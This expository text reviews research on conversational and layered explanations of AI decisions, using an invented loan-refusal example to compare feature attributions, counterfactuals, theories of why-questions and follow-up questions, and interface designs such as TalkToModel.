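Suppose a bank employee tells the refused applicant that the missed payments lowered the score more than anything else, and the applicant asks, "What if I clear them?" The question depends on the employee's answer to make clear what "them" means. Even if the applicant said "my missed payments" instead, the question would still depend on that answer, because without it the applicant might never have thought to ask.

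### Four kinds of dependence

| Kind | Loan question | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | "What if I clear them?" | Earlier words that show what "them" means |
| Prerequisite | "Would a lower debt ratio help?" | Knowing what "debt ratio" means |
| Prompting | "Why is that used at all?" | An earlier answer that gave the applicant a reason to ask |
| Shared purpose | "Is my payment record right?" and "What would get me approved?" | A decision that both answers serve, such as whether to contest the refusal or reapply |

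A question that depends on an earlier one only by reference can be reworded to stand alone. If the earlier question is a prerequisite, the person needs to know its answer but can have learned it anywhere. For example, an applicant who works in a bank already knows what a debt ratio is and doesn't need to ask.

An answer prompts a question when it leads someone to ask it. Even a journalist who had never applied for a loan could ask why the bank uses debt ratios and understand the reply. So when a question follows an answer in a transcript, the answer may not have prompted it.

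An applicant could ask questions with a shared purpose in any order, so they aren't necessarily follow-up questions. But the answer to one can change the answer to another. For example, if the record shows a missed payment that never happened, the applicant needs 6 more points for approval instead of 22.

A question can depend on earlier ones in several ways. For example, the applicant's question "Why is that used at all?" depends on an earlier answer, which makes clear what "that" refers to and gives them a reason to ask.

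### Why the largest factor doesn't show how to get approved

The bank's feature attribution gave missed payments a share of −16, income −10 and the debt ratio −2. An applicant who asks "why" and hears these figures will probably think of the missed payments first. But even if they disappeared from the record, because the bank corrected an error or the entries expired, the score would reach only 54 and the bank would still refuse the application.

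If the applicant also reduced the debt ratio to 0, the score would be 40 + 20 − 0 − 0 = 60, which is just enough for approval. So the input with the smallest share can make the difference between refusal and approval. Its share is small because the attribution compares the applicant's ratio of 30 with the reference ratio of 20, and that difference of 10 percentage points changes the score by only 2 points, while reducing the ratio from 30 to 0 raises the score by 6.

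*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) makes the same distinction between how much an input contributed to a decision and whether changing it would reverse the decision. If a bank tells an applicant that income and loan amount mattered most, the applicant still doesn't know whether changing one of them would be enough to reverse the decision, whether both would have to change, or whether even changing both would fail.

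They propose explaining the decision directly. Someone first chooses a comparison value for each input. A set of inputs E then explains the decision if it meets two conditions:

- Changing every input in E to its comparison value changes the decision.
- Changing only some of the inputs in E does not.

The second condition keeps unnecessary inputs out of the explanation. The table applies this test to the refused applicant, using comparison values from the bank's reference case (income 60, no missed payments, debt ratio 20).

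| Inputs changed | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 48 | Refusal |
| Missed payments | 54 | Refusal |
| Debt ratio | 40 | Refusal |
| Income and missed payments | 64 | Approval |
| Income and debt ratio | 50 | Refusal |
| Missed payments and debt ratio | 56 | Refusal |
| All three | 66 | Approval |

Only income and missed payments together pass the test. Changing all three inputs also brings approval, but the change to the debt ratio is unnecessary. If the comparison value for the debt ratio were 0 instead of 20, missed payments and debt ratio together would reach 60 and become a second explanation, so the choice of comparison values matters here too. Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest that average values may suit a manager who wants to know why the system rejected an application, while an applicant who plans to reapply may need values from similar people the bank approved.

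They also construct a case in which the input with the largest Shapley value cannot affect the decision. Three inputs, A₁, A₂ and A₃, can each be 0 or 1, and all are 1 in the case to be explained. The score is A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃ = 22, and the system acts on any score of 1 or more. The Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10, so A₃ seems most important. But setting A₃ to 0 leaves a score of 2, so the system still acts.

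Calculating the shares for the decision instead of the score gives A₁ and A₂ one half each and A₃ nothing. A system with the score A₁ × A₂ produces the same three shares, but setting either A₁ or A₂ to 0 reverses its decision, whereas in the original system both must be 0. Someone who wants a different decision therefore can't tell from the shares whether changing one of the two is enough.

### Taking one answer for another

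People don't always notice this gap. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a fictional applicant for a higher credit card limit, whom a model had given a score of 31. The participants saw three explanations, one at a time: a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation, and a set of curves showing how the score would change if one input changed. For each, they had to answer four questions:

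- Which three inputs had the biggest effect on the score?
- Did the current value of a particular input raise or lower it?
- Would increasing that input lead to a higher or lower score?
- What could the applicant change to get a score of 50?

None of the explanations could answer all four questions. Participants generally understood what an explanation showed, but they rarely concluded that it left a question unanswered. Four participants took the feature attribution to show what would happen if an input increased, and three used it to decide what the applicant should change. One reasoned that three inputs had contributed negatively, so their values must be low "and we need to increase them". At the invented bank, this reasoning would lead the applicant to miss more payments and take on more debt.

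The mistake also occurred in the other direction. Seven of the nine thought that the inputs in the counterfactual explanation had mattered most to the original score. Someone who learned that clearing the missed payments and all debts would bring approval might assume that the debt ratio had been a major reason for the score of 38.

The task may have encouraged such mistakes, because the researchers told participants to answer from the explanation alone, which suggests that it contains the answer. But some participants kept their interpretations even after seeing all three explanations together and asking a chatbot for more. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that first points out what the current explanation cannot show and then offers a suitable one. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognise unsupported conclusions.

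An applicant who believes the attribution already shows what to change has no reason to ask how to get approved. Others may sense that something is missing but not know how to ask about it. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) presents a tool for explaining automatically generated plans. Lay users in a pilot study often struggled to formulate questions, so the tool suggests some.

### Van Fraassen's why-questions

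The philosopher Bas van Fraassen offered an account in 1980 that shows how two questions can both begin with "why" and still require different answers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes it, a why-question has three parts, Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩:

- P is the topic, the fact that the person wants explained.
- X is the set of alternatives with which the person contrasts P. It is a formal version of the foil in Miller's account.
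- R is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of information counts as a reason.

An answer has the form "P, rather than the other members of X, because A", where A is the kind of reason that R specifies. For example, someone who asks why an electrical conductor is warped may want to know why this one is warped and another is not, or why it is warped now when it used to be straight. They may also want to know what caused the warping, or what purpose the shape serves in a power station.

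The account specifies how the applicant's question in the loan example differs from the one the attribution answers. The applicant asks why the loan was refused (the topic) rather than approved (the alternative). The attribution explains why the score was 38 rather than 66, and only each input's share of that difference counts as a reason.

Two questions can also have the same topic and alternatives but differ in their relevance relation. When the applicant asks "Why is the debt ratio used at all?", they may want evidence that the ratio predicts repayment, or to know the bank's purpose in using it.

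Van Fraassen's account also partly explains how one answer prompts another question. On his view, a why-question arises only if what the people in the conversation already accept implies that the topic is true and the alternatives are false, and doesn't rule out a relevant reason. "Why does the model use my debt ratio?" doesn't arise until the applicant learns that the model uses it. An answer can also remove a question. "Why did my age count against me?" no longer arises once the applicant learns that the model doesn't use age.

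But many questions arise at any moment, and the account doesn't predict which one the applicant will ask. A related definition in logic has the same limitation. According to *A Cut-Free Sequent Calculus for Defeasible Erotetic Inferences* (2018), a set of statements evokes a question if their truth guarantees that the question has a true answer, but they don't imply which answer is true. The statement "Missed payments lowered the score most" evokes "Would clearing them be enough?", since the answer must be yes or no and the statement implies neither. In classical logic, however, it also evokes "Did it rain in Oslo yesterday?" The definition separates open questions from settled ones, but doesn't identify which open questions a person has reason to ask.

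The best-known objection to van Fraassen's account, made by the philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon in 1987, is that it places no limits on the relevance relation. Someone could define a relation of "astral influence" and then explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the stars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that van Fraassen could reply that accepted scientific knowledge rules out such relations, but notes that the distinction between explanations and non-explanations would then depend in large part on background knowledge.

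The bank example has a similar problem. The account can represent both a question about shares of a 28-point difference and a question about what would have led to approval, but it gives no way to tell from the word "why" which one the applicant means. It also can't directly represent "How do I get approved?", which is about how to bring about something that hasn't happened rather than why a fact is so.

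### Roberts's questions under discussion

Van Fraassen analyses one question at a time, while the linguistics paper *Information structure in discourse* (Roberts, 2012; first circulated in 1996) analyses how the questions in a conversation relate to one another. It treats a conversation as a joint inquiry in which people accept questions and then try to answer them.

In this account, the meaning of a question is a set of possible statements. For "Who did Mary invite?", the set contains "Mary invited Alice", "Mary invited Grace" and so on. A complete answer settles whether each statement is true, and a partial answer settles at least one. Roberts says that one question entails another, written Q₁ ⊨ Q₂, if every complete answer to the first also completely answers the second.

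For instance, "Who ate what?" contains "What did Hilary eat?", which contains "Did Hilary eat bagels?" If there are only two people and two foods, four yes-or-no answers settle the original question.

At the bank, "Which combinations of inputs lead to approval?" contains "Would clearing my missed payments be enough?" The bank's formula and threshold completely answer the first question, and anyone who has both can work out the answer to the second. "Why did I score 38 rather than 66?" doesn't contain the question about missed payments, because you can't tell from the three shares alone whether 54 points would be enough for approval.

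Roberts also defines a weaker relation that takes into account what people in the conversation already accept. Suppose the applicant knows the score and the threshold, and knows that the effects of the inputs simply add up. The share of −16 then implies that clearing the missed payments would raise the score to 38 + 16 = 54, so in this context the answer to "why" does settle whether clearing them would be enough.

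The applicant still can't tell what a debt ratio of 0 would do, because the attribution only covers the difference between 30 and 20. To work that out, they also have to know that every percentage point counts equally. The bank could therefore help applicants use the answer to one question to answer the other by stating its threshold and describing how its model combines the inputs. If the inputs interacted, the applicant couldn't predict even the effect of clearing the missed payments from the shares and the threshold alone.

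Accepted questions that still need an answer form a stack, with the most recent on top. Once people have answered a question, or decided that they can't, it comes off the stack and the one below becomes current again. A complete answer to a newer question must, together with what people already accept, give at least a partial answer to the older ones. A conversation at the bank might go like this:

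1. The applicant asks, "How can I get approved?"
2. The applicant then asks, "Would clearing my missed payments be enough?" The employee says no, because the score would be 54. This question comes off the stack, but the original one remains.
3. The applicant asks, "And if I also paid off all my debts?" The employee says yes, because the score would be exactly 60. The applicant now knows one way to get approved and may not care about the others.

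The stack explains why "and if I also" makes sense in the third step, because the question about approval is still open. But Roberts models the meanings of questions rather than their wording, so the analysis begins after someone has worked out what "also" or "them" refers to. Software has to work this out before it can answer.

The account includes shared purpose because people's practical goals influence which questions they pursue. An applicant deciding whether to contest the refusal may ask whether the payment record is right and how long an appeal takes. Neither question contains the other, and the goal explains why the same person asks both. But the account takes such goals as given, so it doesn't help an employee find out what the applicant is trying to decide.

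Prerequisite questions are harder to fit into this account. The answer to "What is a debt ratio?" doesn't by itself rule out any way of getting approved. Roberts discusses a similar difficulty with the questions "What kinds of seafood will John eat?" and "Isn't John allergic to clams?" If he is allergic, he won't eat clams, but if he isn't, he might still avoid them for another reason, such as keeping kosher. The proposed solution is an unspoken question that connects the two: "What reasons would John have for not eating clams?"

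An unspoken question such as "What does that explanation mean?" might likewise connect the definition of a debt ratio to the applicant's goal. But the more freely we can add unspoken questions, the less the account rules out.

Prompting fits Roberts's account least well. Asking "Why is that used at all?" may not help someone get approved, and Roberts treats leaving a question unfinished to take up a different one as breaking the rules of conversation, although people may return to the original question later. But someone who has just been refused a loan may care as much about whether the bank's criteria are reasonable as about how to meet them.

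### Follow-up questions in recorded conversations

In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) started from transcripts rather than theory. They collected 398 explanation dialogues from journalists' interviews, US Supreme Court cases, question sessions on Reddit, and conversations with chatbots. They labelled the parts by hand, for example as why-questions, explanations, acknowledgements, arguments or follow-up questions about the explanation just given.

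The protocol they derived from these sequences specifies which step can follow which. After a question, the explainer either explains or asks for clarification. The questioner can acknowledge the explanation, ask a follow-up question or dispute what the explainer said. A dispute opens an argument within the explanation, and the explanation can continue afterwards. A follow-up question keeps the dialogue on the original question and topic, while a new topic starts a new dialogue.

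At the bank, "What is a debt ratio?" would continue the explanation of the score, but "How do I appeal?" would probably begin a new dialogue. The researchers ended a dialogue whenever a question raised a new topic, so their protocol doesn't represent how questions on different topics can help someone make the same decision.

"What" questions were the most common type, but this category included every question that wasn't a "why" or a "how", such as "which" and yes-or-no questions. The frequency of follow-up questions is also hard to interpret. People asked more of them when a chatbot was explaining than when a person was. *Towards a Grounded Dialog Model for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report on the same transcripts, attributed this to a chatbot that kept asking unrelated questions to disguise its weaknesses. Some of these follow-up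 questions may therefore reflect poor answers rather than growing interest in the topic.

The researchers tested the protocol with 14 people playing *Ticket to Ride*, a computer game about building railway routes. Software predicted an opponent's plans from their moves and eye movements, and a hidden experimenter put the predictions and explanations into words. In one dialogue, the player learned which route the opponent would try to extend, asked "Is he going to Pittsburgh?", then disputed the reply and insisted that the opponent was heading for El Paso.

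The protocol fitted 96 of the 101 dialogues. The other five failed because steps overlapped. In one sequence, for example, the player asked a follow-up question and an argument began before anyone had answered it. The good fit is partly a result of the test's design, because the hidden experimenter also followed the protocol and was supposed to end a dialogue if the player took a step it didn't allow. The protocol also predicts only what type of step can come next. It can predict that a follow-up question may come after an explanation, but not that an explanation about missed payments will lead to a question about clearing them.

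The Titanic chatbot built by Kuźba and Biecek recorded questions about an actual predictive model. Only one of the 621 conversations included an explicit question about why two passengers' predictions differed. More often, users implied the comparison with a short follow-up such as "what about Jack" or "what about other passengers". These follow-ups are unclear without the earlier exchange, because "what about Jack" could be a request for Jack's chance of survival or for the reasons behind it.

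Users asked how to improve their chances in 24 conversations and asked "why" in 73. These counts don't include the order of the questions, so we don't know how often people move from "why" to "how do I get approved", a step designers may want to anticipate.

### What practitioners want

For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 26 people who regularly used explanation methods. Fourteen were doctors who also did research, and 12 were policy researchers studying models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. All of them used feature attributions and usually focused on the five to eight most important inputs.

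Of the 26 people interviewed, 24 disliked being unable to follow up on an explanation, and 23 disliked being unable to ask their own questions. One called it "extremely frustrating" to get a single explanation and have no way to continue. When asked what a conversational system should do, 23 wanted it to preserve context and allow follow-up questions. Twenty-four brought up interactive dialogue without the interviewers suggesting it.

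Participants also wanted other things. Twenty-four said that a system should report how accurate its explanations are, and the same number wanted to avoid learning commands. Twenty-one wanted responses in real time, and 17 wanted the system to choose the explanation method. Lakkaraju and colleagues turned the interviews into five design principles:

- **Interact appropriately:** understand a continuing series of requests and match each to a suitable explanation.
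- **Respond appropriately:** give informative and satisfying explanations that fit the context.
- **Calibrate responses:** indicate reliably how much confidence an explanation deserves.
- **Reduce the effort:** make models easier to understand, with little or no programming.
- **Consider context:** interpret each request in the light of earlier requests, responses and data.

The last principle deals most directly with reference, because a system that ignores earlier requests can't interpret "What if I clear them?" An invented conversation in the paper also shows prompting. A user asks why a model predicts a high risk of lung cancer for a group of women over 65, and learns that the main factors are smoking and living in a large city. The user is surprised that living in a city matters so much, and the system then reports that changing this input can reverse the prediction for 4 of the 15 women.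 The user's surprise thus moves the conversation from how important an input is to whether changing it would alter the outcome, the same step the refused applicant has to take.

The interviews are good evidence that these practitioners wanted to ask follow-up questions, but they don't show whether a conversational system would improve the practitioners' understanding or decisions, because no one tried such a system during the study. The participants were also professionals who examine many predictions, while a refused applicant may have only one decision to understand and no experience with explanation methods.

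## Arranging explanations so that people can move between questions

People can ask follow-up questions without typing them. If the bank knows what refused applicants usually ask, it can prepare answers and connect them with buttons or links, or print them on sheets of paper. Its designers then have to decide which questions to answer and how a person gets from one answer to the next.

### Starting from users' questions

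Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, turned the XAI Question Bank into a method for product teams, with advice from 21 designers, data scientists and researchers at one technology company. It has four steps:

1. Designers ask future users what questions the AI would have to answer to be useful, effective and trustworthy. They also ask why users want to know and what a good answer would look like.
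2. They sort the questions into types and decide which types matter most. Separately, they summarise what users want the answers for.
3. Designers and engineers choose an explanation method for each of the most important types.
4. They build a prototype, check it against the users' purposes and revise it.

In 2020, a team working with a large hospital applied the method to a system that predicts a patient's risk of events such as an unplanned hospital stay. The team interviewed nine doctors and research nurses and asked them to imagine using the system. The interviewees came up with 54 questions, between three and 12 each, with an average of six.

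The participant with 12 questions had a lot of experience with AI systems. Her questions fell into three groups:

- Five were about a patient's risk, such as what the main risk factors were.
- Three were about treatment. She wanted to know whether she could adjust the patient's care, and what had worked or failed for patients with the same risk profile.
- Four were about the system, including why its developers had chosen this model and which medical conditions the patients in its training data had. She asked these only after the interviewer probed further about what would make her comfortable using it.

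One person can have several questions about a single output, at least when an interviewer asks for them. Some of her questions also depended on others. She needed to know this patient's risk profile, which she would learn from the answers to her first group of questions, before she could ask what had worked for patients with the same profile. She wanted to know about the system so that she could decide when to rely on her own experience, especially if a prediction conflicted with it.

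The team ranked the question types by how many questions each contained and prioritized four. All nine participants asked why-questions, six asked how to lower the risk, five asked about the data and four asked about performance. The performance questions were about where the system might fail, such as which patients it worked less well for, and none mentioned standard accuracy figures.

Each type got its own part of the screen. A chart ranked the patient's risk factors, a pop-up window described the training data, and an error bar next to the prediction showed its uncertainty. For questions about lowering the risk, the team used a method that finds which inputs would alter the prediction most if they changed.

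The first version of that panel was of little use because it listed things nobody could change, such as earlier emergency visits. One participant had said in the interviews that suggestions must be actionable: "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July". The engineers excluded inputs that couldn't be changed, and the team linked the rest to practical help where it could. For example, "smoking" now led to information about quitting and support programmes.

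This repair allowed for a follow-up question, since someone who learns that smoking raises a patient's risk will probably ask how to help the patient stop. But the other panels were only placed side by side. The ranking showed how often people asked each type of question, but not which they asked first or which answers led to further questions. At the bank, similar panels would show that missed payments had the largest share and, separately, that an income of 84 would lead to approval, and the applicant would have to work out how the two were related.

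People may not manage to move between questions on their own. Xuan and colleagues displayed three explanations together that contained every answer their interviewees needed, yet some interviewees held on to their earlier mistakes.

The method does preserve some connections, because the team analysed users' purposes separately from their questions. The team found that people asked "why" for several reasons, including to understand the patient, choose the next step and judge whether a prediction was reliable. Teams can also add questions that come up during testing. Liao and colleagues withheld the final design and the last round of user research for proprietary reasons, so it is unknown whether the finished system helped the clinicians.

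### Actions that start from an explanation

In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) argue that a simple explanation of a complex model always leaves something out, so people who receive one should be able to explore further until they are satisfied. They propose seven actions for doing this, shown here with invented questions about a loan.

| Action | What the refused applicant might ask |
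|---|---|
| Change the comparison | Why refuse me now, when you approved me last year? |
| Ask for more detail, perhaps about one group of cases | How does the model treat people with two missed payments? |
| Ask what led the model to its output | Which past loans influenced my score most? |
| Test how sensitive the output is | What is the smallest change that would get me approved? |
| Change the terms of the explanation | Can you explain this with my monthly repayments instead of my debt ratio? |
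| Change the input | What if one of those missed payments was a mistake? |
| Adjust the model | Can the model ignore payments I missed while I was in hospital? |

The last action would suit the bank's analysts better than an applicant. It is also technically difficult, because people see a simplified version of the model, and there may be no way to translate a change to that version into a change to the original.

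Weld and Bansal illustrate the idea with software that decides whether a picture shows a dog or a fish. It correctly recognises a fish, but the explanation makes the user worry that the software relied on the background. The user asks for the training pictures that most influenced the decision. These contain sea anemones, but the software also seems to have recognised a clownfish. To check, the user removes the background from the original picture, resubmits it and looks at the new explanation.

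In this design, a doubt about one answer leads to the next, and the user chooses which action to take. The example is a written dialogue, but Weld and Bansal think a graphical interface would probably work better. The system also wouldn't need to interpret language to tell what some references mean, because an action would apply to the picture or explanation on the screen.

The proposal was not tested with users. A likely weakness is that people have to notice that something is missing before they explore further. The participants who took a feature attribution as advice on what to change did not notice anything missing, so they might not have explored further.

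### Showing more detail on request

A more common arrangement, which designers call progressive disclosure, gives a short answer first and more detail on request. In *Human-XAI Interaction*, Chromik and Butz reviewed 91 publications and identified it as one of four design principles. In one system they describe, a "Why?" button next to a recommendation opens a simple bar chart, and a second button opens a more detailed chart comparing several recommendations.

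The main reason to layer explanations is that too much information puts people off. Interviewees for *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) preferred guidance to seeing everything at once, and the researchers observed that users often read only the first sentence of a long text. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) plans three layers for software that classifies reviews: a plain-language summary, then the passages that influenced the classification, then a ranking of the features.

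In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) tested layered explanations with people who had no technical knowledge of AI. The explanations were about a system developed to predict Austrian job-seekers' chances of finding work. The system never went live, and the project stopped in 2021 over privacy objections.

The researchers wrote 36 questions about the system and printed each one with its answer on a separate sheet. The questions were in four sets of nine, covering the data, the system's details, its use and its context, such as who was responsible for it. Each set had three levels of detail. Participants started with the basic sheets and an overview of all the questions, and could request the other sheets at any time.

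The levels were meant to follow the order in which a reader's questions would arise. Someone who learns which features the system uses might next ask how much weight each one has, and then how the system calculates those weights. Participants chose what to read next, but the researchers had decided which information was basic and which was advanced.

In the study, 31 people worked in eight groups and 12 worked alone. They used the sheets to answer four questions about a fictional job-seeker named Harald, including how the system would rate his chances and whether he could appeal. They also decided whether the employment agency should introduce the system.

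On average, people working alone answered about three of the four questions correctly, while people in groups answered about two. Everyone had the same sheets, so this difference doesn't show whether layers helped. Measuring their benefit would require a comparison with people who received the same information without layers.

Participants also rated their understanding before and after using the sheets. The rating stayed the same for 20 of the 43, rose for 12 and fell for 11. Yet some whose rating hadn't changed said they now understood the system better. Schmude and colleagues suggest that people judged their understanding against how much information they knew existed, and that the overview had shown them how much more there was to learn.

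The levels sometimes hid what people needed. The basic sheet on the system's details gave only rough weights; the exact ones were at the second level. One group tried to calculate Harald's chances and couldn't see why the general weights differed from those in the exact calculation. None of the groups completed the calculation, although several people working alone did. Some participants said the information most important to them was at the third level.

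Participants' questions were also connected in ways other than going deeper into a topic. A social counsellor first supported the system because it might save staff time, but opposed it after seeing the details of its features, because it favoured men and counted care duties only against women. A technical answer had led to a question about fairness, which a more detailed technical sheet would not have settled.

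Many participants found the material confusing or excessive, and the two groups of job-seekers had particular trouble with it. One of them compared the language to letters from a court. Schmude and colleagues suggest, but haven't yet tested, a digital version with simpler language, summaries, links between related sheets and recommendations for what to read next. The links could lead from the weights to the reasons for choosing them.

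### Adding detail when a case requires it

In both designs, people have to ask for more information. *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) instead adds information when a new case requires it. Its example is a model that predicts house prices from the number of bathrooms, living area, quality grade and building age. The explanation approximates the model by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results.

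One set of weights doesn't describe every house well. The method therefore finds a dividing line, in this case a living area of 2,500 square feet. For the smaller houses, which are more typical, the explanation uses a base weight *w* for each input *x*:

Estimated price = sum of *w* × *x*

For the larger houses, it keeps the base weights and adds an extra amount, Δ*w*:

Estimated price = sum of (*w* + Δ*w*) × *x*

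In one version, each additional 1,000 square feet adds $95,000 to the price of a smaller house. For a larger house, the explanation shows the same $95,000 plus an extra $120,000, for a total of $215,000. The method penalises large extra amounts while fitting the weights, so many stay at or near zero and people have less to remember.

The extra information appears depending on which house is on the screen, and the algorithm sets the dividing line, so the user makes no choices. People see the base weights before they have to understand the exceptions, which takes care of one kind of prerequisite. This doesn't help someone who wants to know something else, such as where the data came from.

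After a first study with 14 students, Bo and colleagues ran an online experiment with 160 people. Each participant saw one of four types of explanation:

- one set of weights for all houses
- two unrelated sets, one for smaller and one for larger houses
- base weights with extra amounts for larger houses
- a different set of weights for each house

For each of 30 houses, participants first estimated the model's price without an explanation. They then saw the explanation, estimated again and were told the model's price. When estimating without an explanation, people who had learned a single set of weights were off by about $270,000 on average, compared with about $173,000 for the other three groups. For larger houses, the two explanations that treated those houses separately led to better estimates than the explanation that gave each house its own set of weights.

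But people who learned base weights and extra amounts did not make significantly better estimates than people given two unrelated sets of weights, nor did they remember the weights significantly better. The clearest advantage was speed. They took about 47 seconds per estimate, as did people given a single set, while the other two groups took about 56 seconds.

The results may not apply to people who struggle with numbers, because another 336 people failed the screening, which included questions on how to use the weights. The experiment measured how well people learned to predict the model's output, which is different from finding answers to their own questions.

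### Planning which explanation comes next

Wijekoon, Corsar and colleagues (2024), in *Tell me more*, specify in advance how one explanation can follow another. Their Intent Fulfilment Framework sorts users' questions by five purposes: judging how well a system performs, finding out what to do, checking that it follows rules, understanding how it works, and finding its faults. Each question has a recommended explanation, which can lead to others in three ways:

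- A complement adds to the first explanation, for example by describing a chart in words.
- A replacement gives a different explanation that may suit the person's purpose better.
- A validation offers a way to check the first explanation.

In a sample conversation with a loan chatbot, an applicant asks how the system reached its decision, sees a feature attribution and asks for more information about it. The applicant then asks what to change and receives a counterfactual explanation. Before acting on it, the applicant asks for confirmation, and the chatbot shows similar applications.

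These links are more informative than levels of detail because they also show what the second explanation is for. The label "validation" can be too strong, though, because the fact that similar applicants got loans doesn't prove that a particular change would lead to approval. The bank can check this directly by entering the changed values into its model.

The tool looks like a chat, but users choose from the options it presents. Researchers and people who know the field decide beforehand which explanations can follow each other, and the user decides whether to continue. Three researchers who had themselves applied for loans chose six questions for the loan version.

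Wijekoon and colleagues compared two versions of the chatbot with 54 people who played the role of applicants. Both versions let participants ask several of the prepared questions, but only one, used by 29 people, also offered follow-ups to each explanation. Those 29 rated the explanations as more satisfying and spent about 18 minutes on the study, compared with about 13 for the other 25.

The study doesn't show that the follow-ups caused the difference in satisfaction. The researchers compared the number of positive answers in each group rather than the percentage, which favours the larger group. The version with follow-ups also added a written description to every explanation, because most participants weren't experts. Several people in the other group asked for such descriptions in their feedback, so the descriptions alone may have caused the difference.

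The researchers also found that people with follow-ups explored fewer purposes, and inferred that these people had already found what they needed. But the participants may equally have been tired after a longer session. The study measured satisfaction, time, paths taken and written comments, but didn't test whether people understood the loan decision.

### A question map for the loan applicant

A designer could combine these ideas in a question map, which records what a person needs to know before each question and what they may ask afterwards. Here is part of one for the refused applicant.

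| Question | What the applicant needs to know first | Answer | Likely next questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a score of 38 mean? | Nothing | The bank requires 60 points, so the applicant is 22 short | Why did I score 38? What would get me approved? |
| Why did I score 38? | What a debt ratio is and what the reference case is | Compared with a reference case that scores 66, missed payments took off 16 points, income 10 and the debt ratio 2 | Is my payment record right? Would clearing the missed payments be enough? |
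| Is my payment record right? | Which entries the bank counted | The dates of the two missed payments | How do I correct an entry? |
| Would clearing the missed payments be enough? | The approval threshold | No, the score would be 54 | What would get me approved? |
| What would get me approved? | The approval threshold and which inputs can change | For example, an income of 84, or an income of 52 and no missed payments | How long does a missed payment stay on my record? |

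Applicants should still be able to open any question at any time. The map only determines which questions appear next to an answer and which terms need a definition. Applicants who don't know a term could open its definition where the term first appears.

The most important link follows the answer to "Why did I score 38?" Below that answer, the bank could state that the figures don't show what would lead to approval, and put a button for asking what would next to the statement. Applicants who would otherwise assume they should change the factor with the largest share then have a reason to continue.

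Some answers also have to change when others do. If one missed payment turns out to be an error, the score rises to 46, and the income needed for approval falls from 84 to 68. The bank has to recalculate the answers after a correction, because fixed text would give the applicant the wrong income target.

The "likely next questions" in the table are guesses. A team could replace them with evidence by extending the interviews in the question-driven process. After each question, the interviewer would give a realistic answer and ask what the person wants to know next. Recording each question with the one that followed it would preserve the order that the hospital team's ranking lost. Click records collected after launch would help less, because they would partly reflect which links the designers chose to offer.

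### Menus and free questions

A menu shows people what they can ask. This matters most for beginners, who may not know that the bank can tell them how often its model is wrong, or how to ask. One participant in the loan chatbot study liked the suggested questions because they helped them decide what to do next. The bank can also check its prepared answers before anyone sees them.

But a menu contains only the questions its designers expected. When Liao and colleagues tried their process on a second system, one for analysing crime data, users asked about configuring their own models, which the question bank didn't cover. The art historians who tested an image search tool also asked 11 questions that weren't in the bank. A menu probably won't include an applicant's question about whether a payment missed during a postal strike counts.

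Even when designers expect a question, users may word it so differently that it is hard to match to the designers' version. The clinicians asked about a patient's medical history or fitness, or used the medical terms "sensitivity" and "specificity", where the question bank uses more general language. The team had to translate their questions before sorting them. An applicant facing a menu likewise has to work out which general question covers a particular concern.

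Adding questions makes a menu more complete but harder to use, as the 36 sheets about the employment system showed. Some questions don't need their own entry, though. The bank can answer every "what if" question about the three inputs with a single form, where the applicant can enter a different income, for example, and see the new score.

For questions the menu does not cover, the bank could add a field where applicants can ask in their own words, and pass these questions to an employee. They would also show what the menu is missing. If software answers them instead, it first has to work out what each question means.

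## How a conversational tool interprets a follow-up question

After learning that missed payments lowered the score more than anything else, the refused applicant types "What if I clear them?" A conversational explanation tool needs five steps to turn that question into a calculation and the result back into a sentence.

| Step | What the tool does with "What if I clear them?" |
|---|---|
| Interpret the words | Recognises a "what if" question about removing something |
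| Recover what is missing | Finds in the dialogue history that "them" means the two missed payments and that the question is about this applicant |
| Choose an explanation method | Picks a new run of the model with a changed input instead of another feature attribution |
| Run it | Calculates 40 + 20 − 0 − 6 = 54 |
| Word the result | Replies that the score would be 54, so the bank would still refuse the loan |

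Mistakes in the first two steps are hard for the applicant to notice, because the other steps can still work correctly. If the tool took "them" to mean debts, it would report a score of 44, which is correct for debts but doesn't answer the applicant's question. Even "clear" is ambiguous. The applicant may mean paying the overdue amounts, but the score rises only if the entries disappear from the record.

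A follow-up question often changes one part of an earlier question and leaves the rest unstated. *Mediators* (Feldhus, Ravichandran and Möller, 2022) proposes a design for tools that explain text classifiers and lists four such changes. A person can edit the input, limit the explanation to part of it, name a different alternative for comparison, or ask for a different explanation method. The tool has to take the rest of the question from the dialogue history.

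The conversation history can also show what a person still needs to learn. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a language model use the conversation to track what the user understands, for example by remembering that a topic was unfamiliar. At the bank, an applicant who had to ask what a debt ratio is will probably also need a definition of "reference case". The tools described below mostly use the history more narrowly, to work out what a question refers to.

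### TalkToModel: questions as short programs

The older approach translates each question into a small programming language. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, built such a tool for models that work on tables of data. A grammar defines which operations the language has and how they combine. Some operations select cases or change an input, while others make a prediction or compute an explanation. The translated question is called a parse. In simplified form, the parse of "What if this applicant had no missed payments?" would be:

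select this applicant → set missed payments to 0 → predict

A language model translates the person's question into a parse. At each point, it can only choose words that the grammar allows next, so the parse always runs, even if it doesn't match what the person meant. To train the model, the developers wrote template questions with their parses, and software filled in the names of a dataset's inputs. This typically produced 20,000 to 40,000 training examples per dataset.

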